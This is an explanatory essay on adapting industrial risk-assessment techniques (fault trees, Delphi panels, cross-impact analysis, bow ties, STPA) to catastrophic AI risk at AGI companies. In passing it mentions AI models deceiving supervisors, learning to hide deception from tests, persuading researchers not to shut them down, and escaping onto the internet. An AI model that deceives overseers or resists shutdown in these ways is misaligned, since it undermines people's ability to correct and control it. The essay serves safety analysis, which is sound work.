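Koessler and Schuett knew of only one earlier academic review of several established techniques for catastrophic AI risk. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) is about AI vastly more intelligent than people, and it recommended fault and event trees. Barrett and Baum both worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and later commented on a draft of Koessler and Schuett's 2023 review.

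In their simplest fault tree, a catastrophe requires four conditions: superintelligence is physically possible, someone builds it, it gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and it acts unsafely. An OR gate covers building it either directly or through a simpler AI that repeatedly improves itself. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) gives a more detailed tree, which covers only the self-improvement route and has six conditions. Superintelligence through self-improvement must be possible, someone must create the initial AI, and containment must fail. People must also fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI must not make them safe itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on them.

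The 2016 paper gives no probabilities for these conditions because many are so uncertain. Reasonable people could make guesses that lead to very different results. In an invented example, if each of the six conditions had a 50% probability given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. At 80% each, it would be about 26%.

In the 2017 chapter, Barrett and Baum accepted that many of the parameters would have no empirical data, and proposed asking experts instead. Specialists in superintelligence would help design the tree, and specialists in technological forecasting would estimate the numbers. Barrett and Baum warned against simply averaging the estimates of experts who disagree about fundamental assumptions, since the average would hide the disagreement. They also thought the analysis could be worth doing without rigorous numbers, because the discussions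 needed to build a model are often more useful than its output.

Koessler and Schuett criticized the chapter for giving no criteria for selecting techniques, not listing the others considered, dealing only with a superintelligence takeover, and not being specifically for AGI companies. They also objected that fault and event trees reduce risks to binary events and linear chains of causes. That objection is not entirely fair to the chapter, because one of its event trees has a branch for every year from 2015 to 2100 in which a breakthrough might occur.

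The more serious problem is that an ordinary fault tree cannot represent feedback. Suppose a company shortens its safety tests because a rival is about to release a model, and the rival responds by shortening its own. Each decision is both a cause and a consequence of the other. Causal mapping can represent this loop, so this part of the criticism is sound. But the 2023 review did not solve the lack of data, since the Delphi technique and cross-impact analysis also depend on expert judgement.

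### Why safety cases did not turn up

The appendix does not list safety cases or assurance cases (a broader term that also covers arguments about properties such as security), and the main text does not discuss them. They could have been among the 50 or more techniques without an entry, but the design of the search more likely explains their absence.

The search was for ways to identify, analyse or evaluate a risk, and a safety case does none of these by itself. Jackson and colleagues describe risk models as providing evidence, such as causal pathways and probabilities, that a safety case organises into an argument for a deployment decision. Someone who starts from a catalogue of assessment techniques will find many sources of evidence but may never come across safety cases.

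Even if Koessler and Schuett had found safety cases, they might have rejected them. They rejected the nominal group technique, a structured way for a group to discuss ideas and vote on them, partly because it is most useful for decisions about risks, which they count as risk treatment. They rejected hazard analysis and critical control points, a method from food safety, partly because it already leads into treatment. They could have raised a similar objection to a safety case, since its purpose is to support a decision to operate.

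The closest entry in the appendix is on reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The appendix rejects this approach because it is similar to risk matrices, which are more common. In British nuclear regulation, however, ALARP is tied to safety cases. According to Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, operators submit a safety case to show that they have reduced risks this far, and must justify any claim that further reductions would cost disproportionately more than they are worth. A risk matrix ranks risks but does not require the operator to justify anything to a regulator.

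Behrens and Özcan, writing for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. They asked who sets the acceptable level of risk and who has to prove that it has been met, and these questions soon led them to safety cases. Two of the four industries, including nuclear power, are also in Koessler and Schuett's 2023 review, so the choice of industries cannot explain why that review omitted safety cases.

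### The excluded techniques in 2026

Koessler and Schuett treated some of their exclusions as provisional. They wrote that companies should reconsider the techniques for human reliability if, for example, employees had to oversee a dangerous AI system or its use. Some of their own examples suggest that such oversight already existed or soon would. In one, a model under evaluation might go unwatched when researchers change shifts, and in another, people review how customers use a model.

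The need has since become clearer. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) cites systems from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI that can operate a computer. If an employee checks 1,000 actions by such a system each month, two of which are dangerous, and misses one dangerous action in 20, a dangerous action gets through every ten months on average. Human reliability analysis is a family of techniques for estimating figures like that one in 20. But it works best with data on how often people make mistakes at a task, and figures from a nuclear control room may be misleading when the supervised system could be trying to deceive its supervisor.

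For hardware techniques, the review gave three examples of changes that would justify reconsidering them: safety mechanisms built into hardware, AI systems that keep other dangerous AI systems in check, and AI in critical infrastructure. A company that relies on one AI model to block dangerous output from another is arguably an example of the second. Even so, the hardware techniques may not work. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, and combine their failure rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts this way, and fine-tuning or a new release can change how it makes decisions. Their argument supports the review's decision to exclude techniques that depend on component failure rates.

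They nevertheless kept the broader method, probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how severe the outcomes of different sequences of events are. An assessor begins with a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor then traces pathways from these features to possible harms, and from harms back to features. The assessor places likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than calculating an exact probability from past failures, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

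Broad bands avoid false precision, but assessors still choose them by judgement, and unprecedented harms have no past record against which to check that choice. The main improvement is that critics can see which assumption produced the estimate.

By September 2026, researchers were again discussing several of the rejected techniques. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on how to structure a model of AI risk. They list fault trees, event trees, chain event graphs (a relative of event trees), Bayesian networks and influence diagrams as options. The 2023 review included none of these among its ten techniques, although it mentions event trees as an aid to scenario analysis. Koessler and Schuett had left out Bayesian networks, which show how the probability of each event depends on others, because of their similarity to cross-impact analysis.

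Monte Carlo simulation has also returned. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Malcolm Murray and others that turns expert estimates into probability distributions, draws repeatedly from them, and calculates a range for the expected annual damage. This use of simulation varies the estimated probability of a catastrophe instead of depending on one to occur in a run, so the objection that it would overlook rare events is much weaker.

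The techniques returned because governments and companies increasingly want numbers that they can compare with a threshold, not because hardware had become more important. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods. The preference for qualitative techniques is therefore the most outdated of the 2023 selection criteria.

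Numerical risk estimates are not necessarily reliable. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, which is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of an alarm and a valve that share a sensor. Ordinary Bayesian networks also cannot represent feedback loops. Jackson and colleagues are candid about these problems, but their assessment is not independent, because Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote it and it compares Murray's method with one that Jackson had proposed.

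### An industry without failure records

All of these attempts face the objection that the older techniques depend on engineers being able to specify the ways a system might fail and put bounds on them. Engineers can do this in nuclear power and aerospace, as Jackson and colleagues note, but they cannot do it for a general-purpose model that people use in open-ended settings.

A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer makes a similar point in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. The engineer writes that safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of industrial processes, while AI companies have benchmarks. In the engineer's view, traditional risk assessment methods "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of AI smarter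 than people.

Koessler and Schuett concede much of this and never claimed that their techniques would be sufficient. They also warn that people who use a technique badly may gain a false sense of security. They claim only that companies should not skip the straightforward step of learning what other industries do.

That is a reasonable position on techniques that mainly organise people's thinking. A fishbone diagram takes only an afternoon to draw and doesn't require a failure rate. Even the engineer writing for MIRI finds some of the old concepts useful, such as the distinction between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. If a company trains a model to pass tests for deception, the model may learn to deceive without failing the tests, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

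The position is weaker for techniques that produce likelihoods, because an expert's guess can look like a measurement once it is in a table. It also lacks direct evidence, since the review cites no trial in which an AGI company used one of the ten techniques and found a risk it would otherwise have missed. The review acknowledges that fishbone and bow tie diagrams sometimes only set out what people already know.

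According to the engineer writing for MIRI, mature industries do not begin an operation unless they can establish its safety with the required level of confidence. On that view, missing failure records are a reason to delay a dangerous system, whatever they imply for the choice of technique. The ten techniques include no such rule, so a company that cannot estimate a risk must decide for itself whether to go ahead.

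## Techniques for finding risks and estimating their likelihood

Six of the ten techniques that Koessler and Schuett chose help a company find risks, trace their causes and estimate how likely they are. A company can use any of them alone, but the results of one are often the starting material for another. To see how, imagine an AGI company that plans to release a new model next year and wants to know what could go wrong. (The company and its numbers are invented.)

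### Scenario analysis

In a scenario analysis, a team describes several possible futures and looks for the risks in each. It picks a few driving forces, the events or trends that it expects to matter most, and combines them. In Koessler and Schuett's example from the energy industry, natural gas development may be favourable or unfavourable, and the government may direct the industry or leave it alone, which makes four scenarios. The team writes a story about how each scenario could come about and discusses what might go wrong in it.

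An AGI company might build scenarios around the number of rivals and whether the law requires safety tests. In the scenario with many rivals and no legal requirement, it might cut its tests short and release a model with a dangerous capability that nobody had noticed. Koessler and Schuett also suggest working through emergencies, such as a leak of the model or its escape onto the internet. The company can keep the scenarios and treat it as a warning if events begin to follow one of the worse ones.

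The technique gives no guidance on which driving forces to choose, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. The number of scenarios also grows quickly with the number of driving forces. Two forces with two outcomes each give four scenarios, but six give 64, which is more than a team can discuss properly. Koessler and Schuett add that there is little evidence that scenarios developed this way come true, so a company should use them to think of risks and not as predictions.

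### The fishbone method

The fishbone method works backwards from an undesired event to its causes. A team writes the event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draws a bone for each category of cause, commonly machinery, people, environment, methods, management and money. It then fills in the bones by asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In one example, the event is the failure of an aircraft tyre. One cause under machinery is mismatched tyres, and one cause of the mismatch is that someone replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

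An AGI company could take a risk it found through scenario analysis, such as "evaluators miss a dangerous capability", and write it at the head of a fishbone diagram. On the bone for methods, the team might write that the tests were too short. Asking why might reveal that managers brought the release forward, and asking why again might reveal that a rival was about to release a model. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a model that avoids being shut down during an evaluation. The bones of that diagram could include the model's capabilities, the evaluation process and the researchers, since the model might talk one of them out of shutting it down.

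A fishbone diagram has only straight chains of causes, so the team cannot use it to show that the company's own plans also affect the rival's plans. A team that forgets a category will miss the causes that belong in it, which is one reason to have a good list of categories beforehand.

### Typologies and taxonomies

Typologies and taxonomies provide such lists. Strictly speaking, people derive a typology from concepts and a taxonomy from data, but in practice they often mix the two. Biological laboratories use a taxonomy that sorts viruses by their genome, structure and way of replicating. Aviation uses the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which divides the causes of human mistakes into unsafe actions by individuals and latent conditions in the system around them. Unsafe actions are either errors or violations, each with further subdivisions. An investigator who blames a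 crash on a pilot's misjudgement can see from the scheme that the airline's working conditions still need checking.

Classifying risks can also reveal gaps. Researchers at Google DeepMind sorted published accounts of how AI could accidentally cause an existential catastrophe into a table. The columns were three sources of misalignment: an AI system exploits a flaw in the goal it was given, learns the wrong goal from its training, or does both. The rows were two paths to catastrophe: an AI system seeks power, or several systems interact badly. Two of the six cells were empty. Each empty cell still has to be examined to determine whether it is a risk that everyone has overlooked or a combination that makes no sense.

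Koessler and Schuett recommend that AGI companies use at least two typologies of catastrophic risks, because one will probably miss something, and review them every three or six months. This is a lot of work. Google DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models, for example, has 23 authors. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett could find no public information on whether AGI companies had typologies or taxonomies of catastrophic risks.

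Companies can now start from the four kinds of risk that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act treats as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for these four areas, but does not claim that it works for more diffuse risks, such as disruption of the labour market. The paper also describes a 2025 framework by Chin that characterises catastrophic AI risks on seven dimensions, including intent and reach, and then maps the steps from each hazard to the harm.

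A classification for a single area can be much more detailed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) classifies cyberattacks by actor, target and method of attack. It has five levels of actor, from amateurs to the most capable states, and four groups of targets, which makes 20 pairs before methods are counted. Murray and colleagues cut the possible combinations to nine scenarios by dropping unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and by favouring attacks that have been common in the past. Favouring common attacks gives them better data, but it works against one of the main purposes of a taxonomy, which is to find risks that nobody has seen yet. They acknowledge that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach.

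### Causal mapping

In causal mapping, a group writes down events related to an issue, clusters them, and draws arrows from each event to the ones it influences. It then looks for loops and for events where many arrows meet. Koessler and Schuett's industrial example is a project to connect renewable energy to a local electricity grid. Missed deadlines, rising energy prices and tenants who did not sign up could all make the project more expensive, so cost overruns emerged as a major concern.

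The AGI company can put the causes from its fishbone diagram on a causal map and add the missing arrow from its own plans to the rival's. The map then has a loop in which each company gives the other a reason to hurry. Koessler and Schuett think causal mapping is especially helpful for this kind of competition. They also suggest mapping how one dangerous capability contributes to another, so that a company knows which to test for first. They reproduce an earlier map by Losi that contains a loop in which ineffective regulation reduces support for new regulation.

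The usual form of causal mapping doesn't give likelihoods. The company's map shows that an early release would put pressure on the rival, but not how likely the rival would be to give in. There are hardly any data on this, so the company has to get estimates from people.

### The Delphi technique

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s, originally for military purposes. It collects forecasts from a group without letting the most senior or talkative member decide the answer. A facilitator sends the same questions to several experts, who answer independently and explain their reasoning. The facilitator then shares the answers and reasons without names, and the experts can revise their estimates. This continues until they agree or stop changing their minds, usually after two to four rounds. In a 1976 Delphi study, experts estimated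 what percentage of cars would be electric within ten years.

Panels range from a few people to a hundred or more, and the panel for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* was even larger.

Koessler and Schuett suggest that a company use the Delphi technique before releasing a model, to estimate how competitors will react. OpenAI had already asked professional forecasters about the release of GPT-4, who predicted that a delay would reduce competitive pressure. A Delphi panel could have estimated the probability of specific reactions, such as a competitor releasing a similar model. Before training, a company could tell experts the planned architecture, data and computing power, and ask which dangerous capabilities are likely to emerge.

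Koessler and Schuett cite evidence from Rowe and Wright (1999) that, for known quantities and near-term forecasts, Delphi is usually more accurate than either the average of individual judgements or an unstructured group discussion. Its accuracy may depend heavily on how much detail the experts exchange between rounds and how much they know about the subject and about forecasting. A company that circulates only the average estimate may therefore lose much of the benefit.

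Koessler and Schuett found only one study of long-term forecasts. Its participants forecast the future of the mental health profession in the United States, and researchers checked the results 30 years later. The participants had correctly predicted whether an event would occur in 14 of 18 scenarios, and their timing for those 14 was accurate to within about one to five years. Someone tossing a coin would get 14 or more right only about 1.5% of the time. Chance is a weak baseline, though, because someone who predicted that every event would occur would also have done well if most of them did. The study also concerned gradual change in an established profession, so it is weak evidence of how well a panel would forecast an AI catastrophe.

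Another drawback is that consulting experts takes a lot of time and money. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. In a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. An AGI company also has to decide how much to tell outsiders. Experts who know nothing about an unreleased model can't say much about it, but the company may not trust them with its secrets even if they sign a confidentiality agreement.

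### Cross-impact analysis

A Delphi panel can estimate the probability of each event separately, but the company's causal map showed that the events influence each other. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how likely each event is, and then how likely it would be if each of the others occurred. The results go into a matrix with every event on both axes. Software checks whether the estimates are consistent and generates likely scenarios from them. Analysts can then change one estimate and see how the rest change, which helps them find the most influential events.

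In a study of humanoid robots, the events were advances in the technologies such a robot needs, and some of these advances were much more closely correlated than others. In 2023, Kilian and colleagues applied the technique to AI and identified four clusters of futures, each with different risks. One cluster had slow progress among protectionist countries, and another had fast progress centred outside the West.

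The consistency check is easiest to see with two events. Let A be the event that the rival releases its model in the next six months, and B the event that the AGI company releases its own model early. The experts estimate that

- P(A) = 0.30
- P(B) = 0.40
- P(A | B) = 0.60, the probability of the rival's release if the company releases early
- P(A | not B) = 0.20, the probability of the rival's release if the company does not.

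Each figure looks reasonable by itself. But the company either releases early or it doesn't, so the overall probability of A has to be the average of the last two figures, weighted by how likely each case is. This is the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B) = 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.36.

The experts said 0.30, so at least one of the four estimates is wrong. They could raise P(A) to 0.36, lower P(B) to 0.25, lower P(A | B) to 0.45, or lower P(A | not B) to 0.10. Arithmetic alone can't show which correction is right, but the choice matters. If they change P(A) or P(B), the rival remains three times as likely to release if the company does as if it doesn't. Lowering P(A | B) reduces that ratio to a little over two, and lowering P(A | not B) raises it to six. To choose, the experts have to go back to their reasons. Perhaps whoever estimated P(A) assumed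 that the company would probably wait, in which case P(B) is the figure to discuss.

Consistent estimates can still be inaccurate. If the true probability of A is 0.90, then an estimate of 0.36 is badly wrong, even though it fits the other three numbers. Koessler and Schuett think the check might improve forecasts but could not find any empirical studies of its accuracy.

A company can also go wrong by using the matrix to make decisions. Koessler and Schuett explain that cross-impact analysis establishes correlations, whereas causal mapping deals with causes, yet they suggest using cross-impact analysis to test how releasing a model would influence other events. Suppose the experts expect both companies to release their models as soon as a new generation of chips arrives. An early release by one company would then be a sign that the chips had arrived, and P(A | B) would be high for that reason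 alone. Holding back the model would not slow the rival down. To avoid this mistake, the company should ask what the rival would do if the company chose to release early and everything else stayed the same.

The number of questions is a more practical obstacle. With ten events, each expert has to give ten basic estimates and 90 conditional ones, and the exercise can take months. Most of the software also relies on Monte Carlo simulation, so the technique can overlook rare events, as Koessler and Schuett accept. It is therefore better suited to analysing competition between companies than to analysing a catastrophe that might result.

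### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

Since 2023, researchers have mainly used expert panels to estimate how much harm a given score on a capability test implies, a question the review did not address. Much of this work comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Malcolm Murray, who led it, had given Koessler and Schuett input on their review.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study based on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Each exercise comes with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. They asked cybersecurity experts to imagine a criminal group attacking a large company with the help of a language model. For each exercise, the experts estimated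 how likely the group was to succeed in creating its malware if that exercise was the hardest the model could solve. Professional forecasters had estimated this probability at 25% without a language model, in a study that Murray was preparing with Schuett and others.

The experts met online for two hours. For each exercise they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise. They concluded that the models of the time raised the probability of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%.

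Very few people produced these numbers. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, and seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The published table has five final estimates for the fourth exercise. Three people in one group gave 55% to 60%, and two in the other both gave 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model, while the second thought that real attacks are much messier than exercises. With only one group, the researchers would have reported near agreement on either about 58% or 33%.

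Revisions are hard to interpret. In the pilot's first exercise, one expert lowered an estimate from 75% to 30% after seeing that the other two group members were at about 25%. The table doesn't include a reason for the change. The discussion may have corrected a misreading, or the expert may have given in to the majority.

For the larger study, published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues modelled whole attacks. The expected damage per year in each of their nine scenarios is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes, times the probability of success, times the damage per successful attack. Suppose 100 groups make ten attempts each, 2% of the attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is then $10 million a year. If AI increased each of the four factors by half, the damage would be about five times as high, or $51 million. (These figures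 are invented.)

The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. These nine assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because it required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. The expected damage fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the average.

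Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts directly on the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Differences in the factors multiply, so if one panel's figures for the three quantities are half of another's, its total is only an eighth as large. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. The researchers recommend against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

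Human experts made odd mistakes too. One estimated that attackers with AI would do about three times worse on one factor than attackers without it, apparently because the expert ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Koessler and Schuett warn that expert forecasting is especially hard for unprecedented events, and that companies should not take the results at face value. A stronger objection is that forecasts of such events cannot be checked at all, so nobody can tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

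*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That fivefold increase would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release such a model. But the chance of seeing no such epidemic in ten years would be 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so ten years without one would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates.

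One way to check forecasters is to test them on similar questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz did this with panels of language models playing experts. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other systems' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. When the two leading models they used played the experts, the panels' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks. The average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other scores. When the researchers also hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation disappeared or weakened, as expected if the panels had been using real information.

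These results are less reassuring than they look. On one benchmark, much of the correlation came from knowing that some types of task are harder than others, and within a single type it was only 0.71. The panellists' plausible ranges contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Estimating a test score from other test scores is also much easier than estimating how many criminals will take up a new tool. Fritz had co-written SaferAI's December report, so the results are not an independent check on its use of simulated experts.

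A better test is to have people forecast an experiment whose results are due soon. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants forecast the results of a randomised trial on language models and laboratory skills. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasts, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. This supports Koessler and Schuett's advice to include outside forecasters with a strong track record. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate, and participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results.

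Participants thought that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found that language models made people five times better at the laboratory work. Such a trial could measure the improvement in laboratory work, but its effect on the likelihood of an outbreak would still be a matter of judgement.

Murray and colleagues also reply that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and the yearly figures do not change, somebody can find the mistake. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to refute. This is a good argument for common crimes such as ransomware, where new figures arrive every year, although victims often hide attacks and criminals may change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI. It does not help with a catastrophe that could happen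 only once. Even for cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues say that people find it hard to judge extreme events intuitively, and they recommend modelling those events separately instead of relying on experts to include them in an average.

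## Techniques for checking whether safeguards work

The AGI company in the previous example now has a list of things that could go wrong and some rough estimates of how likely they are. Many of those estimates depend on how well its safeguards work. Koessler and Schuett chose two techniques for examining safeguards. One is bow tie analysis, in which a team draws a diagram that can be finished in one meeting. The other is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a longer procedure for complex systems, especially those that contain software.

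### Drawing a bow tie

To draw a bow tie diagram, a team writes an undesired event in the middle of a page, its possible causes on the left, and its possible consequences on the right. Lines connect the event to each cause and consequence, fanning out on both sides in the shape of a bow tie. On the lines from the causes, the team marks preventive controls, which should stop each cause from producing the event. On the lines to the consequences, it marks reactive controls, which should limit the harm once the event has happened.

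Koessler and Schuett give an example from manufacturing in which the undesired event is a product that fails to meet its requirements. One cause is a worker using the wrong material, and stickers on the materials are a preventive control. One consequence is a dissatisfied customer, and checking products before they leave the warehouse is a reactive control.

A more detailed bow tie also includes escalation factors, which are conditions that could make a control fail or work less well. For the alarm on the solvent tank, a power cut is an escalation factor because it would silence the alarm. A backup battery is a control on that escalation factor. A full diagram also lists the routine work that controls depend on, such as testing the battery, maintenance, training and audits.

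Suppose the AGI company is about to release its model, and the undesired event is that the model materially helps a serious cyberattack. (The example and its numbers are invented.) A criminal might become a customer or take over an honest customer's account. The company has three preventive controls: checking who gets access, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring use to block whatever looks dangerous. The consequences could include stolen data and hospitals that cannot treat patients. As reactive controls, the company can suspend accounts, warn likely victims and follow an incident plan.

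The escalation factors may be the most useful part of this diagram because a plain list of safeguards would leave them out. For example, the access checks may get weaker if the company starts selling through resellers. An update may make the model less likely to refuse, and the people who review alerts may fall behind during a busy launch.

### How much protection three controls give

A bow tie diagram shows which controls exist and where they act, but not how often they fail. To calculate a failure rate, the company needs a related quantitative method, such as a fault tree.

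Suppose criminals make 20 serious attempts a year to use the model in an attack, and each of the three preventive controls fails in 10% of attempts, independently of the other two. An attempt succeeds only if all three fail, so the expected number of successes per year is

20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 20 × 0.001 = 0.02,

or one every 50 years.

Now suppose the controls share a weakness, as the solvent tank's alarm and valve shared a sensor. Perhaps the company tested all three against the same list of known attacks, so a new kind of attack can get past all of them. If this happens in 1% of attempts, and the controls still fail independently in the other 99%, the expected number per year is

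20 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.22.

This rate is eleven times higher, or about one success every four and a half years. The chance of at least one success in five years rises from about one in ten to about two in three.

The company would struggle to notice the shared weakness by testing its controls one at a time. Each would fail in 10.9% of attempts instead of 10%, and reliably telling those rates apart would take several thousand tests. Adding a fourth control with the same weakness would only lower the expected rate from 0.22 to 0.20, while making the weakness half as common would lower it to 0.12.

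A basic bow tie diagram doesn't show whether controls share a weakness. A team that adds escalation factors is more likely to notice a shared weakness, because it may write the same factor under all three controls.

Engineers have also built a quantitative version of the bow tie. *ReSonAte* (2021), a framework for estimating the risk of an autonomous system while it is running, assigns each threat an expected rate and each barrier a probability of success, both of which can depend on current conditions. The shared weakness could be modeled as one such condition, under which all three barriers have no chance of success. But engineers have to know that the condition exists before they can include it, and they have to estimate more probabilities for every condition they add.

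Those probabilities are hard to obtain for frontier AI, where the evidence on how well controls work is "severely limited", according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Another difficulty is that attackers can try again. If trying again is easy, 20 attempts a year could become 200, which would raise the expected rate tenfold even if the controls were fully independent and no weaker than before.

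### Bow ties for AI

Published bow ties for AI show that even the qualitative version requires careful thought. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, gives an example in which a model provides information on how to create bioweapons. The preventive controls are filtering the training data and red teaming, and the reactive controls are know-your-customer policies and censoring the model's outputs.

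Another team might well put both reactive controls on the left, because a company usually checks customers before giving them access and can block an output before anyone reads it. The example would then have no reactive controls, and the company would learn that it had no plan for after someone received the information. The team therefore has to define the undesired event precisely before sorting the controls.

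*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a bow tie diagram for a larger event, in which people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. The preventive barriers are red teaming, limits on computing power, and interpretability tools for examining a model's inner workings. The barriers on the right include an internationally coordinated shutdown, a prepared incident response, and human oversight.

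Some safeguards are weaker than they look on a diagram. Red teaming and interpretability tools can reveal a danger, but they prevent harm only if someone acts on the findings. Human oversight is also a doubtful remedy when the event is defined as the loss of human control.

These examples illustrate the technique but don't show companies using it. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), researchers used bow ties in interviews with developers of agentic AI products, which can take actions for a user. After a short introduction to the diagram, each developer picked a risk they had already tried to reduce and placed it in the centre. The interviewer then asked about the risk's causes and consequences, the controls the developer had applied, and the difficulties that had come up. This suggests that people need little training to fill in a bow tie. But the interviews only collected developers' own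 accounts of their controls and didn't test whether the controls worked.

Koessler and Schuett warn that companies would need to protect some bow tie diagrams very well, because malicious actors could exploit them. Most respondents to the 2023 survey wanted companies to publish their internal risk assessments, but a company could not safely publish a diagram of all its controls and the conditions that weaken them, so outsiders who wanted to check it would need confidential access.

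### How STPA works

STPA is meant for systems in which causes and controls affect one another. The straight chains of a bow tie diagram cannot show these interactions. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who invented STPA, wanted to account for accidents in which no component fails.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which had to shut down its engines as soon as it landed. Sensors on its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements did not include it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

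They argue that traditional techniques combine separate analyses of a system's parts, which works only if the parts behave independently and have no feedback loops. To calculate a probability, an analyst also has to treat failures as random, which describes software and people poorly. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, applies the same criticism to bow ties, fault trees and several other tools, and says their assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete.

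The handbook's main example is the wheel brakes of an aircraft. Analysts start with losses, the outcomes people want to avoid, such as deaths, injuries and damage to the aircraft. They then list system-level hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. A more specific version is that it does not slow down enough after landing.

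The hazard here is the aircraft not slowing down, and a failed brake is only one possible cause. Leveson and Thomas leave causes for later because naming a component at this stage makes it easy to overlook less obvious causes.

Next, the analysts turn each hazard into a constraint, such as a requirement that the aircraft slow down at a certain rate within a certain number of seconds of landing. They can also write constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. For example, if two aircraft get too close in flight, something must detect this and prevent a collision.

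The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The flight crew is near the top. Below it is the brake system control unit, a computer with an automatic braking function called the autobrake, and below that are the hydraulics and the wheels. Downward arrows represent control actions, such as a command to brake, and upward arrows represent feedback, such as wheel speed. Every controller also has a process model, its internal model of the thing it controls. For the autobrake, this includes whether the aircraft has landed, which can be inferred partly from switches that respond to weight on the wheels.

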